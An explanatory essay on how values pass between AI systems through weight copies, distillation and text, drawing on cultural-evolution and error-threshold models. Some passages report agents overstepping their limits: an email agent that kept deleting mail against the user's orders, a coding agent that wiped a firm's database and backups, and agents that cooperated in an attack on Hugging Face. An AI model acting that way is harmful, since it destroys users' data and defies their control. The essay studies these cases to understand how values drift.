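# Copying accuracy and the inheritance of values in AI systems: exact weight copies, distillation and text

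## How do values pass from one AI system to another?

AI systems get many of their values from earlier AI systems. Developers copy an existing model, train a new model on an older one's output, or write down principles for a model to read. Each of these routes, which researchers call *channels*, passes on some of the older system's habits. An error or a good habit in one system can spread through a channel to thousands of later ones.

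According to theories of cultural evolution, a skill or custom lasts only where people copy it accurately enough. The theorists had in mind learners who copy badly. A computer can copy a file without mistakes, but it can also reduce a page of instructions to one misleading sentence, so applying these theories to machines takes some care.

### Weights, prompts and memory

Most AI systems that work with text are large language models, programs that compute what is likely to come next in a passage. A model is a network of simple arithmetic units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a *weight*. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan of how the units connect, together determine how the model responds to input. A large model has billions of weights.

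Training sets a model's weights automatically, starting from random numbers. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the training process compares its prediction with the actual word, then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model writes fluently. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, or raise the probability of answers that graders score highly. No single weight holds a rule such as "ask first", because the habit comes from a great many weights acting together.

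A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and only the text it receives changes from one conversation to the next. The model can take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The developer usually places a system prompt at the start of the window, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. An agent, meaning a model that can act by running commands or sending mail, may also load a memory file at the start of each session. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents two kinds of memory for its coding agent Claude Code: files that people write, and notes that the agent writes for itself from their corrections. The model treats both as context, and nothing forces it to follow them.

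When a long job outgrows an agent's context window, *context compaction* replaces the agent's working record with a shorter summary so that it can go on working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model writes the summary itself and developers can keep the most recent turns word for word. Developers can also supply their own summarising instructions if the standard summary drops something that a later turn needs. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, lists several other methods.

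### What counts as a value

A *value* in an AI system is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others, which researchers measure by what the system does and says across many situations. A system can have a value in this sense whether or not anything inside it cares about the outcome. Researchers can give the system repeated choices between two options, ask about its preferences in a questionnaire, or watch what it does in a test where it can act, such as freeing space on a dummy computer with a full disk.

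In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questionnaire queries to each of 106 models. They placed the answers on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten value dimensions, alongside those of about 95,000 human respondents to the World Values Survey. Because a model often answers the same subjective question differently on different runs, they represented each model as a distribution of answers instead of a single point. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than any national group in the survey. Most models were also further from their nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other.

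Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have an intrinsic value system. Their data support only the weaker claim that the answers have a stable centre, which is all the definition requires. But a questionnaire captures only what a model says, and a model can answer cautiously and then act otherwise.

### The three channels

Weight copying duplicates the file of numbers that makes up a model. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Values can also pass through text, when principles are restated in a prompt, a summary or a memory file.

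| Channel | What the new system inherits | Where variation comes from | What a copy costs | Who decides which copy is made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight copying | Every weight, and with the weights whatever habits they produce | Almost nothing in the copying itself; later training or compression of the file | Storage and transfer, with no new training | Whoever holds the file; for models with public weights, anyone who downloads them |
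| Distillation | Whatever patterns show up in the teacher's outputs | The choice of questions, the luck of the sample, the student's own starting weights | Generating the outputs, then a training run | The student's developer, who picks the teacher and filters the examples |
| Text | The words, which the new system then interprets | Rewording, omission, a different reading of the same words | A little writing, then computing time whenever a model reads it | Developers, users, and agents that write their own notes and summaries |

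A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a 140-gigabyte file, and copying it takes far fewer resources than training the model. Few studies compare the ways of passing on what a model has learned. One is *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), in which simulated creatures with small neural networks reduce what they have learned to a short formula. Passing on the formula is faster and easier than passing on the weights or examples of behaviour. The paper makes this claim only qualitatively, and for tiny networks, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be for a language model. The formula also loses some of what the creature learned. When a creature updates its own network from its own formula, a perfectly accurate formula would probably leave the weights almost unchanged, but the bias in a real one can change them severely.

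### One principle, three routes

Suppose a developer trains a model to ask before deleting a user's files until it does so in 97 of 100 test cases. If the developer copies the weights to a thousand servers, each copy will ask about 97 times in 100 and fail to ask about three times, at least under the same prompt. Whoever makes the copies doesn't need to know that the model was trained to ask. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its models to have, gives the risk of errors multiplying across many conversations as one reason for a model to be careful about acting on its own judgement.

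In distillation, the student sees the teacher's examples but no stated rule, and few of those examples involve deleting files. If deletion comes up in one of every 1,000 teacher transcripts on average, a training set of 1,000 transcripts has a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of containing no case. With 5,000 transcripts, the chance falls below 1 per cent. A student that never saw a case may still ask before deleting files, because it learned a general habit of checking from other examples or already had one before distillation, or it may delete them without asking.

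There are real cases for the text channel. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. According to her account, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the agent lost the instruction and kept deleting mail while she typed orders to stop. OpenClaw's documentation states that it keeps the full history on disk and changes only what the model sees next, so her instruction would still have been stored where the model could not see it.

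AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records the diagnosis as Yue's own report. Another possible explanation is that an instruction to "be proactive" remained in the agent's files. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier gone through the files to remove every such instruction and thought she might have missed one. Claude Code partly protects against the loss she described by rereading the main project file from disk after a compaction, but this doesn't protect instructions the user gave only in conversation.

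An agent can also receive a rule word for word and still not be guided by it. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes how a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, erased the production database and backups of the firm PocketOS in nine seconds. Afterwards the agent recited a rule against destructive git commands that the user had not requested. The founder, Jer Crane, said that this matched both Cursor's system prompt and his project's own rules. Git is a program for managing versions of code, whereas the agent deleted the data through a call to the firm's hosting provider. Part of the failure may therefore be that the model did not apply the rule far enough beyond its literal wording.

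The channels also interact, since text can shape a model's weights and the model can then produce more text. Anthropic uses its written principles in training, where the model critiques and revises its own answers against them (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document had been used in training, so the model had learned the text well enough to reproduce it. Reproducing the words does not show that the model acts on them, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match them. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) deliberately builds a loop between text and weights, in which models propose solutions, the best go into a shared store, and every model then trains on the store.

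### Lineages, mutation and selection

A *lineage* is a chain of systems in which each system took its values from the one before. Each step in the chain is a generation. A student model starts a new generation, and so does a new session that begins from the last session's notes.

A *mutation* is a change introduced in copying that later copies inherit. If a summary turns "ask before deleting files" into "avoid deleting important files" and the next session starts from that summary, the change is a mutation. An error in one answer is not a mutation if it leaves no trace in weights or notes. AI lineages also pass on what a system learned after its creation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. If a developer retrains a model on Tuesday, every copy made on Wednesday has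 the change.

*Selection* is the process by which some variants leave more copies than others because of their properties. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes that in the AI industry, models with high benchmark scores attract more use and so gain more descendants. Those descendants inherit the whole model, including values that the benchmark did not measure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates selection by 512 users, who tell each other which model they run, what attitude they have prompted it to take and how satisfied they are, but not what strategies their assistants follow. They then imitate whoever does well. A value therefore spreads in this simulation when the users whose assistants act on it do well. The simulation calculates where such imitation would lead, but not how long it would take.

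Agents can also do some of the selecting. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats agents' memory files as their genetic code, which changes as they work and spreads when they succeed. Its main case is the 2026 incident in which AI agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The reports give no sign that any agent made a complete copy of itself, but messages on an improvised board carried information and goals from one evaluation exercise to agents in another.

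### Two kinds of drift

*Value drift* is an unintended change in the values of a system or lineage over time, whatever its cause. For example, a model might ask before deleting any file, its student might ask only before deleting more than ten, and the student's student might delete files without asking and report it afterwards. If nobody intended this change, it is value drift, which can occur within a single lineage.

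*Random drift* is a chance change in how common each variant is in a population when nothing favours any variant. For example, in a population of 1,000 agents, half might ask before deleting and half might not. In each round, 1,000 new agents each copy, without error, one agent picked at random from the previous round. Chance will typically change the number that ask by about 16 in the first round, and the changes accumulate. Every agent has exactly its parent's values, so no lineage has undergone value drift, yet the mix has changed. More accurate copying would help preserve the deletion rule when a teacher passes it to a student, but it would not affect which agents happen to be copied.

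Random drift can nonetheless cause value drift, most plainly in distillation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a probability distribution over separate items, each a capability, a fact or a way of behaving. The model's successor learns from a finite sample of its output. This follows the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of random drift in population genetics, in which every generation is a random sample of the last. Here the "population" is the set of training samples, and the change happens in a single learner. The 37 per cent chance of a sample without deletions comes from applying this mathematics to one generation. It probably overstates the danger for a habit like asking first, which overlaps with many other habits.

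### From human culture to machine culture

The terms used here for machines come from research on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes a tradition, begun in the 1970s, that adapted models from evolutionary biology to social learning. This was possible because natural selection requires offspring to resemble their parents but does not depend on how the resemblance arises. The tradition usually defines culture as including information that people acquire "from other members of their species". In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues used nearly the same definition but replaced the reference to species with "other individuals", so that it could include machines. They argued that machines now alter variation (the different traits present in a population), transmission (the passing of traits by social learning) and selection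 (the spread or decline of traits as individuals adopt some over others). Most of their examples concern human culture, such as how the unfamiliar moves of the Go program AlphaGo changed the way professionals play. They discuss transmission between machines mainly out of concern that models trained repeatedly on machine output will narrow to very few traits. Among humans, they note, every act of transmission risks losing information, because a learner who misunderstands a practice may pass the misunderstanding on.

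## Why do theories of culture say that copying must be accurate?

Many animals learn from one another, but only people clearly improve on what they learn from one generation to the next. Researchers have documented 39 chimpanzee traditions, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting. But Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, found only limited and disputed evidence that any animal tradition has grown beyond what one individual could invent alone. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello attributed this difference to accurate copying. He compared human culture to a ratchet, which turns forwards but cannot slip back. One person improves a tool, others copy the improved version closely, and the next inventor starts from there. If learners copy loosely, the improvement is lost and someone has to invent it again.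 Tomasello thought that language, teaching and close imitation let people copy accurately enough to keep improvements.

Accurate copying matters more when a skill has more steps. Suppose a learner gets each step of making a spear right nine times in ten. The learner will then make a one-step spear correctly 90 per cent of the time, but a twelve-step spear only 28 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power 12). Montrey and Shultz (2020) argue more generally, in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, that the more knowledge a group has accumulated, the more its members must reinvent when transmission fails.

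### How many parents a tradition needs

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, used mathematics to work out how accurate copying must be for a trait to last. In their model, an individual either has a trait, such as knowing how to fish for termites, or lacks it. A *cultural parent* is anyone the learner learns from, related or not. The fidelity, *p*, is the chance that a learner picks up the trait from a cultural parent who has it.

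Suppose a share *x* of the older generation has the trait and each learner has one parent, chosen at random. The learner acquires the trait only if the parent has it (probability *x*) and the lesson works (probability *p*, the copying fidelity), so the share in the next generation is *px*. After *t* generations, the share is the starting share multiplied by *p* to the power *t*. If *p* is below 1, the trait heads towards extinction. More lessons from the same parent slow the decline but don't stop it, because they can't help a learner whose parent lacks the trait.

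Several parents change the result. If a learner has *n* parents, each chosen at random, each one passes on the trait with probability *px*. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *px*)ⁿ, which gives

next share = 1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ

The trait survives only if it can spread when it is rare. In a population of constant size where each learner has *n* parents, each adult is a parent to *n* learners on average. If each of those learners copies the trait with probability *p*, a lone carrier produces about *np* new carriers. The trait spreads if *np* is greater than 1. As it becomes common, more learners have two or more parents with the trait but need to copy it from only one, so growth slows and the share of carriers settles at a stable level. If *np* is 1 or less, the trait dies out however common it was at first. Enquist and colleagues proved that, for any fidelity below 1, *np* > 1 is both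 necessary and sufficient for the trait to persist.

With a fidelity of 0.6 and two parents, the product is 1.2. The stable share satisfies *x* = 1 − (1 − 0.6*x*)², which simplifies to 0.36*x* = 0.2, so *x* is about 56 per cent. With one parent at the same fidelity, the trait almost disappears within ten generations. In the table, everyone has the trait at the start.

| Generation | One parent, fidelity 0.6 | Two parents, fidelity 0.6 | One parent, fidelity 1 |
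|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 64% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 58% | 100% |
| Long run | 0% | 56% | 100% |

The calculation treats each parent as an independent chance to learn, which is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of learners can never master the skill and the other 60 per cent always master it if either parent has it. The average fidelity is still 0.6 and the threshold is unchanged, but the trait settles at 33 per cent because a second parent does not help learners who can never master the skill. Two AI teachers built from the same earlier model might well share blind spots, and a student that learned from both would then gain less than the formula implies.

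Enquist and colleagues checked whether anything else could sustain a tradition that each learner copies from one person. A useful trait might help its carriers live longer and so teach more. At a fidelity of 0.9, though, it would have to lengthen their survival by more than 11 per cent to persist at all, and by 111 per cent to stay with 90 per cent of the population. The researchers thought advantages of that size extremely unlikely. Learners might also rediscover the trait. To keep it at 90 per cent with the same fidelity, however, 47 per cent of the learners who fail to pick it up from teaching would have to find it alone, and a trait that easy to find hardly needs to be taught. Copying only the most successful individual doesn't help much either. With ten lessons at a fidelity of 0.5, a learner should use at least one to copy a random individual unless having the trait makes success more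 than 512 times as likely.

There is little evidence on how high fidelity gets in practice. Enquist and colleagues cite birdsong as one of the most accurate animal traditions, with an error rate of 15 to 25 per cent per generation, even though young birds often learn from several tutors. They consider a human fidelity of 0.9 rare. Some crafts seem to pass from a single parent to a child, but other teachers often help. In one study of the Maya, 64 per cent of sons learned to hunt from their fathers, 13 per cent from other relatives and 23 per cent from people outside the family. Long apprenticeships may make fidelity nearly perfect in a few cases.

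Chance also matters when the population is finite. With 100 individuals, two parents each and a fidelity of 0.6, a single inventor has about a 30 per cent chance of failing to pass the invention on to anyone. Every trait eventually disappears in a finite population, but the time this takes rises steeply with fidelity. In simulations by Enquist and colleagues, a small gain in fidelity turned short-lived traits into almost permanent ones, and the change was sharper in larger populations. They proposed this as the missing step in Tomasello's argument. People can only refine a trait that still exists, so they have far more opportunities to refine one that lasts a hundred times as long.

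The last column of the table shows a case that their mathematics leaves out, because they "consider perfect social learning to be unrealistic" and assumed a fidelity below 1 throughout. With one parent and a fidelity of exactly 1, the product *np* is 1, and a trait's share of the population stays the same on average, whether it is 3 per cent or 90 per cent. Nothing restores the old share after a disturbance. With one parent and any fidelity below 1, the share declines, although this can be very slow. At a fidelity of 0.999, it takes about 690 generations to halve. A copied weight file has one parent and almost no copying error, so its fidelity is 1 or extremely close to it.

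### From keeping a trait to improving it

A trait that lasts is not yet a trait that improves. Lewis and Laland built a simulation to find out whether longer-lasting traits really lead to cumulative change, which no one had tested formally. They tracked the traits of a whole group and left out its individual members. The group could invent up to 10 simple traits from scratch, which they called seed traits, and it started with two of them. They then ran 5,000 events. At each event, one of four things happened:

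- The group invented a new seed trait.
- It combined two existing traits into a new one.
- It modified a trait, usually while keeping the original as well.
- It lost a trait.

The probabilities of the four events added up to 1. Lewis and Laland varied the loss rate from 0.2 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, tried many mixtures of the other three rates, and simulated ten groups for each setting. Each trait had a utility, a number for how useful it was. A modified trait had its parent's utility plus a small random change, positive or negative. A combined trait had the utility of the more useful of its two parents, plus the same kind of change. Less useful traits were more likely to disappear, so the simulation included a form of selection.

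They measured how cumulative a culture had become by averaging the number, complexity and usefulness of its traits over the last 1,000 events and merging these measures into a single score. They then tested how well each rate alone predicted that score. The loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variance, the combination rate 30 per cent and the modification rate about 10 per cent. The rate of entirely new inventions had no significant effect. The percentages come from separate calculations on rates that constrain one another, so they need not add up to 100. Cumulative culture appeared only at loss rates of 0.5 or less, and it was weak at 0.5 and much stronger at 0.4.

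The position of that threshold depends largely on how gains and losses are counted. Nearly every event either adds a trait or removes one, so a group that loses a trait in more than half of its events must end up with fewer traits, whatever the traits are like. At a loss rate of 0.4, it can gain a net of about one trait every five events. The value 0.5 is therefore the point where gains balance losses, and we can't infer from it how accurately anyone has to copy.

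The type of creativity also mattered. At a loss rate of 0.4, the number of traits grew faster and faster when combination and modification were common, but levelled off when the group relied more on invention from scratch. This is probably because the group soon runs out of its ten seed traits, after which only combination and modification can offset the losses. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates could vary independently, to check whether the link between them had produced the main result. The four strongest effects still involved loss, alone or together with another rate. But modification now mattered more than combination, so the ranking of the creative processes is much less certain than the importance of loss.

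A larger gap between these results and the paper's title is that nobody in the simulation copies anything. Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, reasoning that more accurate copying makes traits last longer and losses rarer. That is reasonable, but loss also depends on other things, such as population size. Copying errors can also cause both losses and modifications, while the simulation sets the two rates separately. Lewis and Laland noted that no data existed on the fidelity of different kinds of social learning. They never took the loss rate below 0.2, so the simulation doesn't cover a lineage that loses almost nothing.

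Their results do suggest a risk for such a lineage. When loss was low and modification frequent, the group kept producing new versions and rarely lost any, so poor variants persisted alongside good ones and the population did not settle on a best approach. Lewis and Laland linked this to harmful customs in human societies and attributed it to the lack of loss rather than to modification.

### A threshold for learning from others

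Enquist and colleagues and Lewis and Laland assumed the ability to copy. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, asked when a species would come to rely on copying. They hypothesized that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals, over 200,000 generations. Larger brains could hold more knowledge but raised the risk of death, and knowledge reduced that risk. The tendency to learn from others evolved along with brain size.

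Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated the evolution of brain size and social learning, defining fidelity as the average fraction of a teacher's knowledge that a learner obtains. They counted a culture as cumulative if a typical individual had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. When the population began with widespread social learning, large brains and heavy reliance on learning from others evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85 per cent. The threshold rose to nearly 100 per cent when the population began with individuals who mostly learned alone, a starting point the researchers thought more plausible.

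The starting point matters because copying is a losing strategy until independent learners have built up a stock of knowledge worth copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues also admitted to "stacking the deck" against social learning, since individuals inclined to learn from others could miss a second round of learning. The figure near 100 per cent may therefore be too high.

The 0.85 threshold is not directly comparable with the others because it measures something different. At a fidelity of 0.85, copying alone would leave 44 per cent of the original knowledge after five generations, so learners must make up the rest by choosing better teachers, learning alone or through luck. A better-known limit of this general kind is Eigen's error threshold in biology, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep the best variant in a population.

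In this simulation, learners differ from their teacher even at a fidelity of 1. The program draws each learner's knowledge from a bell curve centred on the teacher's knowledge times the fidelity. At a fidelity of 1, learners therefore match their teacher on average, but individuals end up somewhat above or below. Others can then copy the lucky errors of those who end up above, so even the most accurate setting includes the variation that drives improvement.

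Accurate copying also takes time that learners could spend exploring. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated learners who searched a network of 60 points for six goals, with much larger rewards for the distant ones. Each learner could divide a fixed number of rounds between following a teacher's route and exploring alone. After following a five-step route once, only 5.75 per cent of 10,000 students reached the goal on their next attempt. When the task was too hard to solve alone in the time available, more teaching led to more improvement over generations. On easier tasks, learners did better by exploring.

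The experiments with people that Nakata and Takezawa review fit this pattern. Teaching made no significant difference when participants built paper airplanes, but it helped groups build a basket out of 13 materials. Copying weights involves no such trade-off. Because an exact copy needs no new training, developers can put the effort they save into improving it.

### Traditions that learners rebuild

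So far a change in copying has counted as damage or as luck. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued since the 1990s that many changes are neither. On his account people rarely copy an idea. They take a hint from what they see or hear and reconstruct the rest with their own memories, habits and expectations. Because people have much of this equipment in common, they tend to change things in similar directions. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, accordingly discuss the parts that preservative and constructive processes play in transmission. An *attractor* is a form towards which these reconstructions tend, whatever the starting point. (Model-written text may have attractors of its own.)

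When Hawaiian speakers adopt an English word, they fit it to the sounds of Hawaiian. *B* and *f* become *p*, *v* becomes *w*, and many other consonants, including *t*, *d*, *s* and *g*, become *k*. The result differs from the English word, but it is stable because different speakers change the word in the same way. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues give this example in *Culture without copying or selection* (2021) and call the process convergent transformation. Unlike random copying error, it makes some changes more likely than others, and unlike selection, it doesn't require anyone to prefer one version over another.

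Acerbi and colleagues then tested whether convergent transformation could keep a tradition stable on its own. They scattered 100 items over a square in which each position stood for a variant, such as the length and width of an arrowhead. In every round, 100 new items replaced the old ones, each starting from the position of one old item. In one version, each new item landed a small random distance from its starting point, as in accurate copying with small mistakes. The population changed little from one round to the next, but the errors added up and its centre drifted over many rounds. The centre stayed in place only when the researchers added selection, by picking two old items at random and starting from the one nearer the centre of the square.

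Another version of the model had neither selection nor accurate copying. A new item could land up to twice as far from the old item as the old item was from the centre, but usually in the direction of the centre. The population gathered at the centre and stayed there. When the model mixed random errors with convergent changes, the population settled in the same place. Convergence took over more often when the random errors were small, because small errors left items near the centre, where the model made convergence most likely.

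These simulations show that a tradition can last without accurate copying. They do not show how many real traditions do, because the researchers placed the attractor at the centre and built the pull towards it into the rules. Acerbi and colleagues present the first two models as tests of an argument's logic. They also suggest how evidence might distinguish between the explanations. Under selection with small errors, a population approached its stable form in small steps, and larger populations got there faster, whereas under convergent transformation a population of any size jumped there quickly.

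A tradition can be stable without being inherited, and the difference matters a great deal when the tradition is a value. In the convergent version, the population ends up at the attractor wherever it begins, so nobody could tell from the final state where it started. Suppose a chain of AI systems rewrites a rule about deleting files until every version reads "be careful with important data". The wording might then stay the same for a thousand rewrites, but the developer's original rule would still be gone. An attractor can preserve a value that a developer wants only if the value already lies close to it.

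Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, replied to critics who claimed that ideas in people's heads vary continuously rather than coming in discrete units, that transmission is highly inaccurate, and that learners reconstruct ideas under the influence of attractors. The critics concluded that models of replication are inappropriate, and that learning selectively from certain people can explain neither stable traditions nor cumulative improvement. Henrich and Boyd accepted the three premises for the sake of argument and tried to show with formal models that the conclusions do not follow.

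One of their arguments uses attractors to support the older theory. Imagine a belief on a scale from 0 (the moon has emotions) to 1 (it is just a rock). If people find the middle positions hard to hold, learners will push whatever they hear towards one end or the other, and beliefs will fall into two groups, almost like discrete units. The attractors determine which beliefs are possible, but even a weak tendency to learn from people at one end can decide which belief prevails. The same researchers also argued that a population can keep a trait reliably even if its members copy badly. In the two-parent case above, for example, a fidelity of 0.6 keeps a trait at 56 per cent indefinitely.

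### Accuracy and attraction together

By this stage both camps accept that copying and reconstruction can coexist, so the question is how they combine. Miśta (2018) simulated this in *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors*. He extended a small model of Sperber's in which each item lands in a cell next to its parent's, never in the same one. The items still collect around a few cells because some moves are more likely than others. Miśta placed 1,000 items on a continuous square ten units wide with two attractors. In each round, every item produced five imperfect versions of itself, only one of which survived. Versions closer to an attractor were more likely to survive. He varied how far the versions could land from the original and how much closeness to an attractor improved their odds.

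The table gives the share of items within one unit of an attractor, as the median over 1,000 rounds. If items were scattered evenly over the square, about 6 per cent would be that close.

| Strength of attraction | Small errors (at most 0.75 units) | Mixed errors (0.01 to 2.25 units) | Large errors (1.25 to 2.25 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.5) | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Medium (1) | 39% | 21% | 17% |
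| Strong (2) | 82% | 39% | 29% |

More accurate copying made the attractors more effective at every strength. Miśta concluded that accuracy and attraction can substitute for each other, because weak attraction with small errors gathered as many items as medium attraction with large errors. The maximum size of the errors also mattered more than whether every copy contained one. Attraction in this simulation comes from choosing among five versions, which looks rather like selection, so the simulation supports Sperber's position less clearly than those by Acerbi and colleagues do.

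The benefit of accuracy cannot continue all the way to a perfect copy, because an item can move towards an attractor only if its descendants differ from it. As errors shrink below the smallest in the table, items need more and more rounds to get there. With no errors at all, the five versions are identical and every item stays where it began, so the share near an attractor would remain at about 6 per cent, however strong the attraction.

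### What each side expects of near-perfect copying

Theorists who put preservation first expect traits to last longer as copying fidelity approaches 1. If each learner has one parent, a trait declines more slowly as fidelity rises and stops declining at exactly 1. If each learner has two or more parents, a perfectly copied trait spreads to almost everyone unless it dies out early by chance, whether it is useful or harmful. These theorists do not expect copying alone to improve traits. In the model of Montrey and Shultz, learners who copy almost without error reproduce the population's average trait. Any refinement has to come from individuals who learn something new or from occasional lucky errors, which perfect copying removes. Nakata and Takezawa's results hint at a related drawback, since improvement was less likely when teachers always demonstrated the actions they currently rated highest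 than when they chose with some randomness.

Theorists of attraction expect a different result when copying is nearly perfect. Small random errors leave items near an attractor once they have arrived, so more accurate copying should strengthen the effect of any bias that remains in transmission. A bias too weak to notice in one generation could then determine where a long lineage ends up. The attractor loses its effect only when the changes stop completely, and the tradition then stays wherever its history has left it.

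The two sides also disagree about whether a channel has a fixed level of accuracy. Enquist and colleagues assign the trait a single, fixed fidelity. For Acerbi and colleagues, accuracy depends on the content, because material close to an attractor comes through almost intact while unusual material changes a great deal. Morin makes the same point in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (2016), arguing that the mechanisms that transmit a legend very accurately when it suits people's habits of thought can drastically alter a different input. On this view, a high score on familiar material is weak evidence that a channel will accurately carry an odd or inconvenient value. To test which side is right about a particular channel, one could send through it a value that the receiver would probably have reached anyway and one that it would not, then compare the losses. The losses should be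 the same for a duplicated weight file, because the program that copies the numbers does not interpret them, but they may differ for a model that restates a principle in its own words.

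## How much copying error can selection correct?

If good copies leave more copies than damaged ones, a design can persist in a population even though many copies contain mistakes. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how frequent mistakes can be before the design is lost. He wanted to know how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved any information, and biologists later applied his result to viruses. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains the result using only two types of molecule.

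### Eigen's error threshold

Imagine a very large population of molecules, each a string of *L* symbols. One sequence, the best, makes *s* copies in the time that any other sequence makes one. The copying process gets each symbol right with probability *q*, so it gets the whole sequence right with probability *q*ᴸ. Of the best sequence's *s* copies, an average of *s* × *q*ᴸ are therefore perfect, and the rest join its competitors. When the best sequence is rare, nearly every other molecule makes one copy per round, so the best sequence gains ground only if

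*s* × *q*ᴸ > 1

Otherwise it disappears. The condition has the same form as Enquist and colleagues' rule for traditions, with an advantage in copying in place of extra parents. Solving it for the length gives

longest sequence ≈ ln(*s*) / (1 − *q*)

where 1 − *q* is the error rate per symbol. If the best sequence copies itself twice as fast as its rivals, ln(*s*) is 0.69. With an error rate of 1 per cent, selection can then keep a sequence of about 69 symbols. With an error rate of one in a million, it can keep about 690,000.

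Copying accuracy affects the maximum sequence length that selection can maintain much more than selective advantage does. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length ten times as long, but the advantage would have to rise from 2 to about 1,000 to have the same effect.

Solé and De Domenico (2025), in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, derive the share of the population that the best sequence eventually holds, which in the notation used here is (*s* × *q*ᴸ − 1) / (*s* − 1). The table applies this formula to an advantage of 2 and an error rate of 1 per cent.

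| Length in symbols | Chance of a perfect copy | Final share of the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 30 | 74% | 48% |
| 50 | 61% | 21% |
| 60 | 55% | 9% |
| 68 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 80 | 45% | 0% |

When a population crosses the threshold, it loses its best sequence, but the competitors keep copying themselves. Extinction is a separate limit, which a population reaches when even its best members cannot replace themselves. If a value in AI systems crossed such a threshold, the systems would stay in use without the value.

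Eigen's result creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Mathis and Smith (2025), in *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs*, put the limit for molecules with a high error rate at around 100 units, much too short to encode error-correcting enzymes. Solé and De Domenico point out that the mutation rates of RNA viruses are inversely proportional to genome length, as the formula implies. This support is indirect, and Bull and colleagues noted in 2005 that nobody had yet shown a real population crossing the threshold.

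### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a single fitness peak, where one sequence is best and all the others are equally bad. If each correct symbol instead adds a little advantage, a copy with one error is still better than a copy with two, and selection can act on the difference. This is called a *Fujiyama* landscape, after the mountain's smooth slopes. Such landscapes can lack the threshold, according to *Evolution and Ageing*.

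Researchers disagree about whether an error threshold can occur when some mutants cannot reproduce. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, argues that it cannot. Dead mutants do not compete, so in an infinite population a few copies of the best sequence always remain. But in Bull and colleagues' model, every mutant of the second type dies and a threshold still occurs. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* also argues that a threshold is possible. The threshold seems to depend on whether some living competitor loses fewer of its offspring to mutation than the best sequence does.

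Selection doesn't need a sequence that is best everywhere either. *A Self-Organized Tower of Babel* (2025) simulates agents that do better when they speak the same language as their neighbours, so the best language depends on where an agent lives. Clusters of shared language form at low mutation rates, but when mutation is frequent, agents can no longer pass a language on. The length of the language hardly matters in this simulation as long as the chance of at least one error stays the same.

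Another assumption is that no mutant turns back into the best sequence. If back mutation is possible, the best sequence never vanishes completely, but Bull and colleagues show that a very low rate of it makes little practical difference. Back mutation is rare in a long sequence because it has to change exactly the right symbol.

The formula also assumes a population so large that chance effects average out. This assumption is often harmless. In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), the threshold calculated for an infinite population also works for finite populations of simulated computer programs. But chance matters more when copying is nearly perfect. Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025), in *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, describe a "fidelity catastrophe" that occurs when copying errors are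 too rare, rather than too common as in Eigen's catastrophe. When new variants rarely arise, one variant can take over a small population by chance and dominate it until another replaces it.

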